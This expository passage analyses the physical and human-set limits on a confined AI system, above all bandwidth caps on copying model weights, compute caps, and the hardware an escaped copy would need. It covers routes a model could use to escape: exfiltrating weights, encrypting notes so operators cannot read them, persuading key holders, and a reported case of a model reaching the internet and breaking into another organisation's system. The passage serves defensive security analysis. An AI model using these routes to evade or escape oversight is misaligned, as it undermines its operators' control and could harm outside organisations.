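When all three conditions hold, one route is closed to a confined system, however intelligent it is. Suppose the rack's restrictions can be loosened only with a random 128-bit key, and the system uses all the rack's power for a year to guess it. At 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per key, it tries about 10²² keys and has a chance of about 3 in 10¹⁷ of finding the right one. It would have a better chance if it looked for a mistake in the software or tried to persuade the person who holds the key.

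Light delay constrains a confined system less directly, because the rack already sits near the equipment that guards it. Operators could use timing to check that the hardware is where it should be, since a reply within one microsecond must come from within 150 metres. But they would have to time replies from a special chip rather than from the language model, which takes about 10 milliseconds to write a token and so could be placed only within 1,500 kilometres. Even a correct reply from the chip, received on time, would not rule out a copy of the model running elsewhere.

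A confined system can also gain from strong encryption, because a cipher protects whoever holds the key. If the system can encrypt its notes with a random 256-bit key, its operators can't read them by exhaustive search either. They control the rack, so they could look for the key in its memory, as an intruder would. It would be safer for them to refuse to store or send anything they can't read.

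## Whether limits set by people can do what physical limits do not

Operators who send out only what they can read still have to decide how much of it to send. They can cap the amount, as they can the rack's power, its computation or the hours it runs. They can set these caps at any level, including zero, whereas the speed of light and Landauer's limit are fixed.

A bandwidth cap of R bits per second binds when an action requires the system to send more than R × t bits within t seconds. At one megabit per second, a connection carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, so a system could send a gigabyte within a day but not a terabyte.

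### How long a copy of the weights takes to leave

To run somewhere else, a model needs a copy of its parameters, or *weights*. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the weights of the largest models in the terabytes. At one megabit per second, one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to transfer, while a page of 3,000 characters takes about a fortieth of a second.

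RAND suggested a much tighter cap, enforced by hardware, on all data leaving the machines that hold the weights. The yearly limit would be a small share of the weights' size, for example 5 per cent. For one terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or an average of 12.7 kilobits per second. A full copy would take 20 years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

| What leaves | At one megabit per second | At 12.7 kilobits per second |
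|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit key | 0.3 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds |
| A page of text | 0.024 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| A 500,000-line program (20 megabytes) | 2.7 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| A small model (10 gigabytes) | 22 hours | 73 days |
| A large model (1 terabyte) | 93 days | 20 years |

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a cap works against any attacker. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A more intelligent system can't get around this, but it might need a smaller file. If it could store each parameter in a quarter of the space and still work well, the 93 days would fall to 23.

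The same cap barely affects small messages, because a terabyte equals 330 million pages of text. To delay a single page by a year, operators would have to limit the connection to one bit every 22 minutes, which would make it useless for almost anything else. Critics of physical safeguards point out that an escape may need only one short message. Some valuable secrets are small too. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of the techniques developers use to improve their models.

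### What developers have adopted since 2024

Anthropic introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 to restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker who had broken into much of the company's network would still find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. This aim is more modest than RAND's 20 years because it depends on someone noticing.

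Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter version in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft for developers who want to withstand the most capable state attackers by 2028 or 2029. It would keep the weights in isolated enclosures, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Anything too large for the connection would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft presents the cap as a last line of defence that works even if every attempt to copy the weights goes unnoticed. Nobody is obliged to follow the proposal.

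The draft would make training across several sites difficult, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example, data centres in London and New York exchanged 200 gigabytes after each of a million training steps. At one megabit per second, a single exchange would take 18.5 days and the whole run about 50,000 years. A courier carrying drives could make one exchange a day, which allows only 100 in a 100-day run. Developers would have to train differently or keep each run in one building.

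Strict hardware caps are probably still uncommon. RAND placed them at the fourth of its five security levels. *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, estimates that most leading developers are around the second or third level, with a few perhaps starting on the fourth. This is one speaker's guess, and developers don't publish enough to check it.

### What a bandwidth cap costs in useful work

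A token takes up to about 17 bits to send, so the rack's 100,000 tokens per second need 1.7 megabits per second. A cap of one megabit per second would block two-fifths of those tokens. Under RAND's example cap, only about 760 tokens per second could leave, less than 1 per cent of the rack's output.

Operators can recover much of this loss by compressing the text. A language model can predict most of what another model will write, so the sender needs to transmit only enough to correct the predictions. Rinberg and colleagues used this method to shrink chat text to about a tenth of its size without changing a word. With that compression, the one-megabit cap no longer binds, and RAND's cap lets through about 7,600 tokens per second. Much of what a model writes also doesn't need to leave the system, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping its working notes inside and sending only the final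 answer.

Rinberg and colleagues also tested an extreme version in which the stronger model sends only yes or no. Anthropic's small Haiku model attempted a problem, asked the larger Opus model ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, and revised its answer using the replies. Of the problems that Haiku had got wrong but Opus could solve, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 per cent in the easier sets and 7 to 38 per cent in the harder ones. A strong model could therefore work under a very strict cap on what it sends while a weaker one outside writes the full answers.

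These results overstate what ten bits can do. Haiku did nearly as well on most of the easier sets when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from checking its own work. On one set of school maths problems, it corrected 19 per cent of its errors when it answered its own questions and 23 per cent when Opus answered them. The 72 per cent comes from only 12 problems, and Opus could see the correct solutions while it replied. A company that sells long reports or software couldn't easily replace them with yes-or-no answers.

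The burden of an upload limit also depends on how much a model writes compared with the size of its weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a post from before GPT-5, predicts that the best model's total output will be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights. The author, who claims no expertise in security, gave a 25 per cent chance that upload limits could cheaply make the weights impossible to steal without physically entering the data centre, and a 60 per cent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

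A busy service makes the stronger result harder to achieve. Suppose a company sends its customers a terabyte of text a day. Its cap must allow at least that much, so a terabyte of weights could leave in a day if they took up the entire connection. But every customer would then lose service, and someone would surely notice. A copy limited to 1 per cent of the connection would take 100 days.

The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very costly. Both groups could be right about different systems, since a research model that answers a few hundred questions a day can work behind a narrow connection but a popular chatbot can't.

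### Caps on computation and running time

A cap on computation limits how many tokens the system can produce, whatever it uses them for. The cap can therefore block harmful work and still allow useful work only if the harmful work takes much more computation.

Long, useful tasks can use as many tokens as an intrusion. In AISI's test on the Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens. Suppose a company asks the same model to rewrite a 500,000-line program in another language. At ten tokens per line, writing it once takes 5 million tokens. If the model reads or rewrites every line 20 times while testing it, the total is 100 million. A cap of 50 million tokens per task would stop both tasks, and a cap high enough for the rewrite would also allow the intrusion.

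Real research can cost much more. Anthropic's model used about $100,000 of computing to find the flaw in HAWK, roughly 600 times the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. A developer who wants more research like this can't set a spending cap low enough to stop an intrusion that costs as little as the Zero Energy run.

A cap works better when the useful tasks are short. At the earlier estimate of 4 joules per token, operators could spread the 73 million tokens over a year by limiting the rack to an average of 9 watts. The rack could still write 500 answers of 400 tokens each day, which might be enough for a small team with occasional questions. Or it could hold about 20 persuasive conversations a day, at 10,000 tokens each, so the cap would do little to prevent persuasion.

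Better models also make a fixed cap less restrictive. A 24-hour limit would have stopped GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, but not GPT-6.2 Astra's. OpenAI reports a similar improvement on an internal test with 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra exploited them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens. OpenAI measured this itself, but its result agrees with AISI's. Operators who based a cap on last year's model would have to test each new model and reset the cap.

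### The hardware a copy needs

A copy of the model that left the rack would still need somewhere to run. In 2024 RAND listed only two things that someone with the weights would still need: computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture. RAND thought the architecture was harder to protect than the weights and could be inferred from them.

A terabyte model needs a good server but not a data centre. Suppose each AI chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. Five chips would be just enough to hold the weights, and eight would leave room for the text the model is working on. At the earlier figures of one kilowatt and $2 an hour per chip, eight chips draw 8 kilowatts and cost about $11,500 a month to rent. Many companies could afford this. An escaped system would have to get the money, persuade someone to provide the chips, or break into a computer that already has them.

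Spreading the copy over ordinary computers is possible in principle but very slow. Thirty-two machines with 32 gigabytes of memory each could hold the weights, with almost no room for anything else. Every new token would have to pass through all 32 in turn. At 103 milliseconds per hop, the average internet delay in the 2004 worm simulation, each token would take 3.3 seconds. The 2,400 tokens that the AI wrote in a typical persuasive conversation would take more than two hours, and a million tokens written one after another would take 38 days. Network delay is the limit here, and the speed of light accounts for only part of that delay.

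These difficulties don't apply to small models. A 10-gigabyte model fits on a good laptop and could leave through a one-megabit connection in 22 hours. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* adds that caps protect such models less well because developers often use weaker models to write far more text in proportion to their size, so the cap has to be higher relative to the model's size. The danger depends on what the small model can do, and its escape adds little if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

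### Keeping a cap in place

Caps are the limits most likely to bind a confined system, because operators can set them just above what the useful work needs. They are also easy to check. A one-gigabyte test file should take 2.2 hours to pass through a one-megabit-per-second connection, so if it arrives in a minute, something is wrong. If the cap is set by cables with limited capacity, as RAND proposes, no program can raise it.

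But testing one cable doesn't reveal a second cable that nobody remembered. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and broken into another organisation's system. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that an outside testing company had set up the test incorrectly. The model didn't need to overcome the restriction, because the testers had failed to put it in place.

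Strict limits can also delay work and restrict how a system is used. While preparing GPT-6 Astra that month, OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools and paused any internal work on it that didn't yet meet the new rules. In a later update, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities that developers could build with existing technology, using one-way data links. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, because their limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use.

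A developer that is losing customers or falling behind a competitor has a strong reason to loosen a cap, and even a brief exception can undo most of the cap's effect. If an engineer replaces the one-megabit connection with a 100-megabit one to finish an urgent job, copying a terabyte takes 22 hours instead of 93 days.
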